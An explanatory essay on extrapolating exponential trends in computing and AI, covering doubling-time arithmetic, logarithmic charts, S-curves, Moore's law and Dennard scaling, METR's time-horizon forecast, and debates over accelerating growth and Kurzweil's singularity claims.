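# Exponential trends in computing and AI, and the case for projecting several curves instead of naming a year

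## How exponential growth is measured and projected

Several basic quantities in computing have grown exponentially, by roughly the same factor each year, for long periods. They include the number of transistors on a chip, the number of calculations a dollar buys and, more recently, the amount of arithmetic companies use to train AI models. Forecasters like exponential growth because it is easy to extend. They measure the past rate, continue the curve, and read off either the quantity's size in a later year or the year it reaches a given size.

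The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a survey of forecasting methods, calls this trend extrapolation. The method assumes that the future is a logical extension of the past. It can work well, but a forecaster has to know what drove the past trend, because the projection may no longer hold if those drivers change.

### Growth factors and doubling times

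A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by a constant factor in each equal period. If it starts at y₀ and its growth factor is g per year, then after t years it has reached

y(t) = y₀ × gᵗ

Linear growth, by contrast, adds a constant amount. If a linear and an exponential quantity both start at 100 and reach 150 after one year, then after ten years the linear one is at 600 and the exponential one (g = 1.5) is at about 5,767.

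The doubling time is the number of years T for which gᵀ = 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln g

A quantity that grows 5× a year doubles every 0.43 years, or 5.2 months, which is ln 2 (0.693) divided by ln 5 (1.609). The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.7, so the quantity grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year and takes a little over 17 months to grow tenfold.

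Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model.

The "rule of 70" from personal finance, which divides 70 by the percentage growth rate to estimate the doubling time, is unsuitable here. It works at 7% a year, but 5× a year is growth of 400%, for which the rule gives about two months, less than half the true doubling time.

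### Why the charts use logarithmic scales

On an ordinary chart an exponential curve hugs the floor for most of its history and then shoots up at the right-hand edge, wherever the edge happens to be. The early record is illegible, and the latest few years always look like a sudden take-off. A logarithmic scale fixes this by giving equal distances to equal multiples, so that the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Taking logarithms of the growth equation shows what happens to the curve:

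log y(t) = log y₀ + t × log g

On a logarithmic scale, a quantity that multiplies by g each year plots as a straight line with slope log g. A steeper line means faster growth. If the line bends downward, the growth factor is shrinking, even if the quantity still grows by more each year than it did the year before.

The straight line also makes the growth easier to judge. People tend to underestimate exponential growth and picture it as linear. *Is my visualization better than yours?*, a study of such charts, describes this error, which is usually called exponential growth bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, participants extended epidemic curves that grew by around 31% per step and anticipated the growth more intuitively on a logarithmic scale.

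Logarithmic charts make large deviations from a trend look small. On a chart that spans ten orders of magnitude, a point a fifth of an order of magnitude above the trend line looks almost on it, but its value is 58% higher than the trend.

To measure a growth rate, analysts usually take the logarithm of each data point and fit a straight line. Epoch AI did this for the average computing performance bought per dollar spent on AI chips, adjusted for inflation, over the twelve quarters from 2023 through 2025. It estimated growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The fitted rate averages two very different periods. Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

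### The S-curve

No physical quantity can go on multiplying forever. The standard model of growth that runs into a limit is the S-curve, or logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint at which the quantity reaches half of L, and k is the growth rate at the start (for a quantity that begins by growing 5× a year, k = ln 5). The growth rate at any later moment is

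k × (1 − y/L)

While y is a tiny share of L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and growth is practically exponential. At the midpoint, the proportional growth rate is half its initial value.

Early growth gives little warning of a ceiling. A quantity that starts out growing 5× a year is still growing at a rate of 4.92× a year when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, and 4.26× a year at 10%. Both rates fall within the interval of 4× to 6× for training compute, so a forecaster who knew the growth rate only that precisely could not tell a ceiling at ten times the present level from no ceiling at all.

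Better data would not necessarily show where growth will level off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, construct a family of S-curves that are purely exponential up to half their ceiling and slow down only afterwards. Below that point, curves with quite different ceilings are identical, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements could not distinguish them. They also fitted an ordinary logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1, using five noisy points from before the midpoint. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the growth rate was known in advance. The estimate from any single trial is far less certain than these averages suggest.

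Fits to early data also tend to set the ceiling too low. According to Sandberg and colleagues, they tend to place the midpoint close to the present, which puts the ceiling at about twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, describes the same fault in fitting programs, which flatten the curve as soon as their constraints permit, and recommends preferring the fit with the highest ceiling. For decades, for example, forecasters have predicted an imminent peak in world oil production, reasoning correctly that oil is finite, but output has kept rising.

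Every exponential trend eventually flattens into an S-curve, but knowing this barely helps with forecasting because it doesn't tell us when growth will slow. Estimating that date requires information about the limit beyond the trend's own data, such as how many people there are to connect to the internet or how much money companies can raise for chips.

### Stocks, flows and ratios

"AI compute is growing" can refer to at least three quantities. A stock is a total at one moment, such as all the AI chips in use. A flow is an amount per period, such as the chips sold in a quarter. A ratio is one quantity divided by another, such as performance per dollar. All three can grow exponentially at the same time but at different rates.

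Three measures of AI infrastructure grew at different rates in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies grew by about 70%. A writer could defensibly call any of the three "the growth of AI infrastructure".

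Some published figures confuse stocks with flows. Epoch AI's chart headline says total available computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022, but that rate comes from a regression on the quantity sold each quarter, which is a flow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also gives 3.3× as the growth rate of global capacity, and applies it to a stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents (computing power measured in Nvidia H100 chips).

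Confusing the growth rate of a stock with that of the flow feeding it does little harm while the flow grows steadily, because the stock soon grows at the same rate. The confusion matters when the flow's growth rate changes. For example, if a new kind of chip sells 100 units in its first year, then 600, 1,500 and 3,750 in the next three, the total sold to date is 100, 700, 2,200 and then 5,950. Annual sales growth drops from 6× to 2.5× in one step, but the stock grows 7×, then 3.1×, then 2.7×, so an analyst who watched only the stock would see a gradual slowdown spread over years. If sales then stayed at 3,750 a year, the stock would still grow by more than 60% the following year.

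These are not fanciful rates. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew at roughly 6× a year in 2023 and has grown at about 2.5× since 2024. (The 3.3× figure is lower than one and higher than the other because its window includes both periods.)

The computing power bought in a quarter equals the dollars spent times the performance per dollar, so the growth factors multiply. If spending grows 1.7× a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49×, the computing power bought grows about 2.5× a year, which matches the measured rate. The match is somewhat coincidental, since the 1.7× covers buildings and other equipment as well as chips. Still, growth in computing power can slow because spending grows more slowly, even if chips keep improving at their usual rate.

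### From a curve to a date

To turn a curve into a date, a forecaster picks a threshold, works out how many times larger than today's value it is (the gap), and solves the growth equation for time:

years to threshold = ln(gap) / ln(g)

For a gap of 1,000× the results are as follows.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to grow 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 4.6 months | 0.78 | 3.9 |
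| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 4.3 |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 | 7.5 |
| 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 17.3 |

The first three rows span the confidence interval for training compute, and the date moves by more than a year across them. If growth halves from 5× to 2.5×, the date moves by more than three years.

Forecasters should worry more about errors in a curve's growth rate than about errors in the gap between its current level and the threshold. If the threshold turns out to be twice as high as the forecaster thought, the date slips by one doubling time, which is 5.2 months at 5× growth a year, however distant the threshold was. If growth turns out to be 4× a year instead of 5×, the delay depends on the distance: about eight months for a 1,000× increase and nearly seventeen for a million-fold increase.

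METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, published a well-known use of the formula. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures each model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper's threshold is one month of work, or 167 hours. That is 91 times o3's horizon, or six and a half doublings, which at that rate would take a little under four years from o3's release in April 2025.

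Extrapolating from o3 gives a date around the start of 2029. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029, because they extended the fitted line and o3 was above it. When they used only the 2024 and 2025 models, which had improved faster, the date for the same threshold moved two years earlier, to about 2027, though they had little confidence in a slope fitted to seven models. The 80% interval for their main forecast was also about two years wide, and it covered only measurement noise. They wrote that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from doubts about whether the test tasks resemble real work.

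A logarithmic scale treats equal multiples as equal steps, which creates a further problem for the time horizon that it does not create for a transistor count. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon grew exponentially. But the multiple separating the current horizon from a target may be a poor measure of the work that remains.

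The formula also applies to ratios, which can reveal limits that don't appear when each curve is projected alone. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, the two leading AI companies hold 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year and passes 80% within five years. If both trends continued, the share would reach 100% after 5.6 years, so at least one trend would have to change by then. Whether this kind of cross-check improves forecasts in practice is an empirical question, as is how much anyone can forecast by extending such curves at all.

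## Transistor counts since 1965

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the best-known example of extending a curve in computing. Transistors are the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations. Gordon Moore made the original projection in 1965, when he directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, and revised it in 1975. People have since used "Moore's law" for several different trends, so whether it is over depends largely on which trend they plot.

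### What Moore plotted in 1965

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore plotted the number of components per circuit at which each component cost the least. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many components (transistors, resistors, diodes) on one piece of silicon. In simple circuits, adding components makes each one cheaper because they all share the same silicon and packaging. Past a certain size, more of the finished circuits are faulty, and the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cheapest size was about 50 components per circuit.

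By 1965, the number of components on a chip had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components by 1975, or sixteen doublings from a single transistor in 1959. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, so the projection covered about twice as many years as the data. He didn't expect it to be very precise. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* recounts his later explanation that he had only wanted to convey that the technology had a future.

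Moore checked whether anything would stop the curve. Manufacturers could already space components closely enough to fit 65,000 of them in about a quarter of a square inch, and silicon wafers were an inch or more across. He saw no fundamental reason why nearly all the circuits on a wafer shouldn't work. He also argued that heat would not be a problem, because smaller circuits can run faster on the same power per unit of area.

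Chip complexity then doubled nine times in ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*. This growth of about 500-fold was one doubling short of the forecast, so the forecast was too high by a factor of two.

### Why he slowed the forecast in 1975

Moore returned to the subject after co-founding Intel. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he split the growth since 1959 into three factors. He measured the growth in chip area and the shrinking of the lines etched onto the silicon, and credited the rest to "circuit and device cleverness".

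| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20× | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32× | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100× | 6.7 |
| All three together | about 65,000× | 16 |

Cleverness had contributed the most, but its gains were about to run out. Early chips gave up much of their surface to wiring and to the gaps that isolated components from each other, and cleverness had consisted largely of steadily reclaiming that area for components. The densest memory chip of 1975 already used close to the practical maximum of its surface, and Moore thought cleverness could increase the number of components per chip by at most another factor of four.

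Moore expected chips to keep growing and circuit lines to keep shrinking at their old rates. Those two factors had produced 640-fold growth in sixteen years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. He forecast slightly slower growth, saying the doubling time might be about two years by the end of the 1970s.

Moore found signs of a slowdown by separating the growth in transistor counts into its components and considering how much further each could go. The total count alone showed no such signs, having doubled steadily for sixteen years.

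Some of the change in slope may have come from a change in what Moore was counting. The Computer History Museum notes that the newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. Moore also switched from plotting the cheapest size of circuit in 1965 to plotting the most complex circuits on the market in 1975.

### Transistors, density, cost and speed

Later writers have used "Moore's law" for at least four quantities: the number of transistors on a chip, the number in each square millimeter (density), the cost of a transistor, and the speed of the chip. Simple arithmetic connects the first three:

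transistors per chip = density × chip area

cost per transistor = cost per square millimeter / density

A company can therefore put more transistors on a chip without making any of them smaller. PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025) lists 208 billion transistors for Nvidia's B100 AI chip and 4 trillion for the WSE-3 from Cerebras Systems. The WSE-3 has so many because it is a single chip made from a whole wafer, which other companies would cut into many chips. The microprocessor with the most transistors on the list, Apple's M3 Ultra, has 184 billion, but it joins two pieces of silicon in one package. Counting each piece as a separate chip would halve that figure.

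Transistors can also get denser without getting proportionally cheaper. Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's law defines it as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which implies that the cost of a transistor roughly halves each time. This holds only if a square millimeter of finished chip costs about the same as before. If density doubles but each square millimeter costs 60% more, a transistor gets only 20% cheaper. The industry has been moving in this direction. *CMOS goes 3D* (Van Gerven, 2024) reports that costs are rising with each new generation of chips, while gains in performance and power use have been slowing for more than a decade.

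### Dennard scaling and the end of free speed

Until the mid-2000s, denser chips were also faster because, as transistors shrank, a chip of a given size could hold more of them without using more power. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard described this rule in 1974.

The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move to switch), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers make every dimension 1.4 times smaller. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, and the smaller transistor also works at a voltage 1.4 times lower, which halves V². Even if the clock runs 1.4 times faster, each transistor uses half as much power as before. Twice as many transistors at half the power each leaves the total unchanged, so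 the chip has double the transistors and 40% more speed with no extra heat.

Dennard's rule depends on lowering the voltage at every step, which stopped working around 2006. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) gives two causes that the rule left out. A transistor needs a certain threshold voltage to switch on, and small transistors leak current even when they are off. Shape of Code, a blog on software data, puts the practical limits at about 1 volt and an insulating layer about seven atoms thick.

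With the voltage fixed, shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 and raising the clock speed by the same factor leaves the power per transistor unchanged, so a chip with twice as many transistors produces twice the heat. Even at the same clock speed, each such shrink raises the heat per square millimeter by 40%.

Clock speeds stalled at around 4 GHz, or 4 billion cycles a second, after rising more than 5,000-fold in about 35 years. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740 kHz, according to *CPU DB* by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 because of the stall.

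Transistor counts kept rising, but designers could no longer run one processor much faster, so they used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on the same chip. TechSpot's *AMD launches Zen 6 Epyc 9006 series with up to 256 cores* (2026) describes a recent server chip of this type. Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide among them, so doubling the transistors no longer makes every program faster. Forecasters could therefore no longer use transistor counts as a stand-in for speed, even though the growth trend in those counts had barely changed.

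### Why "2 nm" is not a length

TSMC makes AMD's server chip with a process it calls N2, or "2 nanometer". Nothing on the chip is 2 nanometers long. Process names once tracked the size of a transistor's parts, but for years they have only marked new generations.

Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) lists the dimensions that matter. Imec is a Belgian research institute whose roadmap sets out the generations of chips it expects, from N2 today to A2 ("2 angstroms", or 0.2 nanometers) around 2041. At N2, the gates of neighboring transistors are 48 nanometers apart, center to center, and the closest metal wires are 22 nanometers apart. Designers build logic circuits from standard blocks called cells, which are about 132 nanometers high at N2.

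By the A3 generation, the spacing between gates falls to 39 nanometers and the height of a cell to about 50. Their product, a measure of cell area, shrinks by a factor of about 3.2. If "2 nanometers" and "0.3 nanometers" were real lengths, the area would shrink by a factor of 44. A forecaster who plotted process names would therefore greatly overstate how much cells shrink.

More than four-fifths of the shrinkage (on a logarithmic scale) comes from reducing the height of the cell. According to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026), the spacing between gates approaches its practical limit after the A10 generation, around 2030. To make cells shorter after that, imec plans to stack transistors in pairs, one above the other, in a design known as CFET. As in Moore's 1975 analysis, one way to increase density is running out, and the forecast depends on what replaces it.

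### Did the law fulfill itself?

Transistor counts may have doubled so regularly because the industry adopted the trend as a target and worked to meet it. No law of physics makes them double on a schedule. The Computer History Museum calls Moore's prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Holt, who ran Intel's manufacturing at the time, describes it in *Moore's Law* (2016) as the industry's guiding principle for 50 years.

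The mechanism is plausible. A new generation of chips needs new etching machines, materials, transistor designs and packaging from many companies. Each company has to start years in advance, and none wants to be ready long before the others. A shared roadmap gives them a date to aim for and puts pressure on any chip maker that thinks its rivals will meet it.

But the target can't explain how the trend began, since transistor counts had been doubling for several years before Moore made his projection. Wanting to meet a target also wasn't enough. In 2004, Intel wanted faster clock speeds and had planned products around them, but couldn't achieve them. It's hard to say how much the target mattered, because there is no chip industry without one to compare against.

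The industry's roadmaps have predicted both too much and too little progress. In the 2015 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, chip companies jointly predicted that by 2021 it would no longer be economical to make transistors smaller, and that manufacturers would stack them in layers instead, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). In 2026 imec still expected the spacing between gates to shrink until about 2030.

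Imec's own dates have instead moved later. In an earlier roadmap, described in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, Imec expected stacked transistors to arrive with the A10 generation in 2028. It now expects A10 around 2030 and stacked transistors one generation later, in the early 2030s.

If Moore's law is even partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, a forecast of transistor counts is also a forecast of what companies will pay for. Moore made a similar point in 1975, when he said that manufacturers could keep reducing the defects that limit chip size as long as doing so was worth the money.

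### Is Moore's law over?

Transistor counts on record chips appear to have kept doubling about every two years. The 4004 had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and the M3 Ultra had 184 billion in 2025, an average of one doubling every 2.06 years. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023), a widely used chart, likewise plots the highest count of each year, and a related article on the site says the law accurately predicted 50 years of progress.

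Averages can behave differently. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use and efficiency of computing, has spent about five years compiling processor data, recently with a group at MIT. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026), published in October, presents a first result, a chart of transistors per chip from 1975 to 2025 for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in computers. Koomey wrote that Moore's law is "definitely slowing" and that the data prove it.

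The chart shows the geometric mean for each year, which is the average on a logarithmic scale. If companies release three chips in a year, with 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion transistors, the record is 100 billion and the geometric mean is 10 billion. If the largest chip doubles the next year and the others stay the same, the record also doubles, but the geometric mean rises by only 26%. A few companies building ever larger flagship chips can therefore keep the record on trend while the typical chip falls behind. The geometric mean can mislead too, since it falls if companies release more small, cheap processors.

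Koomey compares the yearly means with two straight lines, one fitted to the whole period and one showing a doubling every two years. Growth has slowed if the later years fall below the trend of the earlier ones. A gap between the two lines would not be enough to show this, because a quantity that doubled steadily every 2.12 years from 1975 to 2025 would end at less than 40% of the level that a two-year doubling implies.

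On November 17, 2026, MIT released the full database, which covers both CPUs and GPUs, the graphics chips now used for much of the world's AI computing. Koomey (2026), in *MIT processor database just released*, presented the same CPU chart as a key result. He doesn't give a doubling time in either of his posts, for the period before or after the slowdown.

The figure of 2.12 years comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis of Wikipedia's list of microprocessors. The doubling time was 2.08 years in the earlier half of the list and 2.44 years in the later half, but a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The later chips were also far more scattered around their trend line, probably because "microprocessor" now covers everything from small phone chips to huge server processors. This result is weak evidence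 against Koomey, because Wikipedia's list favors notable chips and data this noisy could hide a real slowdown.

Logic density is the least encouraging measure because its growth has slowed. An imec chart reported by Wccftech shows density growing 50% a year from 1998 to 2010, which doubled it every 1.7 years, and growing more slowly since. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that imec's roadmap reaches the A3 (0.3nm) node by 2038. If cells shrink 3.2-fold between 2026 and 2038, density will double about once every seven years.

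| What is plotted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the record microprocessor | 1971–2025 | Doubles every 2.06 years |
| Transistors on 247 listed microprocessors | 1970–2026 | Doubles every 2.12 years, no clear slowdown |
| Transistors on the average CPU | 1975–2025 | Slowing, according to Koomey |
| Density of logic cells, as imec plans it | 2026–2038 | Doubles about every 7 years |
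| Clock speed | Since about 2006 | Stuck near 4 GHz |

The table omits cost per transistor because there is no comparable series, but the planned density limits how fast that cost can fall. Density that doubles every seven years grows about 10% a year. If the cost of a square millimeter rises faster than that, transistors get more expensive.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as the end of Moore's law. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap* calls the law "alive and kicking" because the version of imec's roadmap it covers has new generations planned until 2039. Koomey asks whether growth has kept its old pace. Both can be right, but only the pace matters for extending the curve.

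Extending the record-chip trend for another twelve years gives about 57 times as many transistors per chip. Imec's plan for smaller cells would supply a factor of 3.2. The remaining factor of nearly 18 would have to come from larger chips, more pieces of silicon in each package, or stacked layers of circuits, which Imec plans to build after 2030. But each extra layer or piece adds silicon that must be manufactured, powered and cooled, whereas shrinking a transistor used to reduce both its cost and its power use.

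## Long records of computing speed, storage and bandwidth

Transistor counts follow one technology, so they can't show what happens when another replaces it. People computed with gears and later vacuum tubes before they had transistors. To get a longer record, researchers choose a task that every generation of machines performs, such as storing information or doing arithmetic, and measure how well the best machine of each period did it. Some of these records begin in the nineteenth century. Growth sped up over the period they cover, so no single doubling time describes them.

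### Measuring the task instead of the part

In 2006, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published a large collection of long-term records of computing speed, storage and bandwidth. It measures each both in physical terms and per inflation-adjusted dollar.

| Task | Physical measure | Successive technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Storing information | Data per unit of volume | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
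| Moving information | Kilobits per second | Single cables, coaxial cables, optical cables |
| Calculating | Millions of instructions per second | Mechanical calculators, then computers built from vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

These measures track what a technology can do, not how many people use it, as Magee (2007) explained in a presentation on the method. Koh and Magee concluded that all six series grew roughly exponentially and estimated a constant growth rate for each. They later extended the approach to energy technology in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*.

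The economist William Nordhaus built a separate series for *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), starting with calculation by hand. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. The ends of that range differ 45-fold but correspond to about 41 and 46 doublings, so the choice of standard affects the growth rate less than the total improvement. Unlike Koh and Magee, Nordhaus saw a major break in the trend around World War II, with much faster growth afterwards.

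### Keeping only the records

Data on old machines have many gaps, so Koh and Magee kept only the points that beat every earlier one. If machines from five successive years could do 10, 8, 25, 20 and 60 calculations a second, their series would keep 10, 25 and 60. With this rule, a researcher has to find only the best machine of each period. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) used the same rule when they reanalyzed the six series in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*.

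The rule also has drawbacks. A series of records can never fall, and like the record transistor counts, it can stay on trend while the typical machine falls behind. It is also slow to show stagnation. If nobody sets a record for ten years, the series gains no points, and a line fitted to it keeps the same slope.

Errors also do more damage in a series that keeps only records, because an overstated measurement removes every genuine record after it until some machine beats the false value. Understated measurements usually drop out of the series. Nagy and colleagues excluded one entry, for a 2001 server, after Magee confirmed that its data were wrong.

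### Testing for a constant growth rate

Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms of their data. A fit of this kind assumes that the trend really is straight and that each point's deviation from it is independent of the others. Nagy and colleagues examined the deviations and found that neither assumption held. They replaced the straight line with a more flexible curve:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

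Here α and β set the level and pace of growth, and λ sets its shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an exponential, e^(α + βt). Growth is slower than exponential when λ is positive (linear at λ = 1) and faster when λ is negative.

The role of λ is easiest to see in the doubling time. At the growth rate of any given moment, it is

doubling time = (ln 2 / β) × (1 + λ(α + βt))

The doubling time is a straight line in t with slope λ × ln 2. If λ is −0.1, it gets 0.069 years, or about 25 days, shorter every year. If λ is zero, the doubling time is constant and growth is exponential, so we can test whether growth was exponential by testing whether λ could be zero.

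Nagy and colleagues also allowed for correlation between deviations from the trend that are close together in time. If the best computer of 1950 was above the trend, the best one of 1952 probably was too, so the two provide less evidence than two unrelated measurements would. Ignoring this correlation would have made it too easy to reject the exponential.

Even with this allowance, λ was negative in all six series, and each 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Storage, bandwidth and calculation had grown faster than exponentially, both in physical terms and per dollar. The six results are not fully independent, because the physical and per-dollar measures of a task draw on the same technologies.

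The paper's appendix offers a possible reason for this family of curves. If an innovation needs many separate advances and arrives only when the last of them is ready, its arrival date is the latest of many random dates. A standard result in statistics restricts the distributions such a maximum can follow, and with some further assumptions about cost, those distributions lead to the formula above. The argument doesn't explain the acceleration, because it allows λ to be negative, zero or positive, and the negative value comes only from the data.

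### Why the "singularity" dates are useless

If the doubling time shrinks linearly, it eventually reaches zero. The formula then divides by zero and performance becomes infinite, at a point mathematicians call a singularity. Nagy and colleagues calculated a singularity date for each series, but found the errors much too large for the dates to mean anything.

The errors are large because the date depends on extending a line whose slope is poorly known. Suppose the doubling time is two years today. The singularity is 29 years away if λ is −0.1, 58 years away if λ is −0.05, and only 19 years away if λ is −0.15. All three values could easily fall inside one confidence interval, and the date moves indefinitely far into the future as λ approaches zero. Data can therefore show clearly that growth has accelerated and still provide almost no information about the date of the singularity.

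More data might narrow the range, but the date would still not be a forecast of anything physical, because performance can't become infinite and the trend has to change before then. The date also exists only if this particular formula is correct.

### Four curves, one past

Nagy and colleagues compared the power function with three other curves. One was the ordinary exponential. Another was a piecewise exponential, in which growth is constant until some year and constant at a different rate afterwards, which is how Nordhaus read his own series. The last was the double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

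log y(t) = ζ + e^(η + θt)

Its doubling time shrinks by the same percentage every year, so it gets ever shorter but never reaches zero.

A curve with more adjustable parameters almost always fits better, even if the extra ones capture only noise. To correct for this, Nagy and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes each extra parameter by the logarithm of the number of data points. The piecewise exponential scored better than the power function in five of the six series, and the power function scored better than the double exponential in four, but the margins were too small to rank the three. Only the ordinary exponential was clearly worse, as a separate test rejected it in favor of the piecewise exponential in all six series.

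The three remaining curves stay close together over the period we have data for and separate quickly after it. In the following hypothetical example, the doubling time is two years today, and in both smoothly accelerating curves it is shortening by 25 days a year.

| Curve | Doubling time from now on | Growth after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise exponential, after its break | Stays at 2 years | 32× | 1,000× | 33,000× |
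| Double exponential | Halves every 20 years | 63× | 22,000× | 87 million× |
| Power function | Reaches zero after 29 years | 71× | 135,000× | Infinite before then |

The double exponential and the power function differ by only about 30% twenty years before today, but by a factor of six twenty years after today. Thirty years after today, the power function no longer has a value. Noisy historical data can't distinguish two curves that differ by 30%, so a forecaster can't use the data to determine which of these futures to expect.

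Nagy and colleagues thought the curve that fit best might not forecast best. They expected the piecewise exponential to predict poorly despite its good scores, because someone who accepts one change of trend has no reason to rule out another. They also warned that all their scores measured fit to past data. They had not tested the curves as forecasting tools, which would require fitting them to earlier data and comparing their predictions with later data.

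The choice of curve matters much less for projections over a few years. In the example, the highest curve is about twice the lowest after ten years. A forecaster needs to know why growth sped up over the past century to extend the recent growth rate for thirty years, but not for five or ten.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed the double exponential as part of a general theory of technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that people misjudge the future because, like their ancestors, they expect it to resemble the present. He offers one explanation for why growth continues and another for why it speeds up.

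In Kurzweil's account, growth continues because new technologies take over from old ones. Each technology, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve that flattens as engineers exhaust the technology's potential. By then a successor has begun its own S-curve. The overlapping curves add up to one long climb, much smoother than any single curve. For computing, he lists electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In a piece published by Edge, he stresses that Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm, so computing could keep growing even if Moore's law ended.

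Growth speeds up because each generation of technology helps to build the next. In Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), Kurzweil notes that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now use computers to work out many details of the next design. He also argues that progress is exponential to begin with because innovators try to improve things by multiples rather than fixed amounts, and the feedback between generations then raises the growth rate.

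Kurzweil's chart of computing speed rises by about 14 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2000, an average of one doubling every 2.15 years. Growth accelerated over the century, and in his 2001 essay he put the doubling time for computing per dollar at three years in the first half and one year by the end.

Critics have attacked the law both for predicting absurdities and for fitting its categories to the data. The historian Michael Bess makes the first complaint in *Appendix L*. He takes Kurzweil's claim that the twentieth century amounted to twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and that the next two equal steps would take fourteen years and then seven. If every step took half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps would fit into 28 years.

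But a double exponential never reaches a singularity in finite time. If the rate of progress grows by about 5% a year, successive blocks of progress, each equal to twenty years at the starting rate, take roughly 14, 8, 6 and 5 years. These intervals keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit. According to Nagy and colleagues, Kurzweil considered equations that do produce a finite-time singularity and rejected them in favor of the double exponential. Bess is still right that no physical quantity can follow either curve forever.

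The complaint about categories is harder to answer. Kurzweil drew the boundaries between his five paradigms afterwards, knowing how the curve had turned out, and someone else could merge relays with electromechanical calculators or count graphics chips separately. Nagy and colleagues quote a similar warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson about dividing a record into separate trends: "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments."

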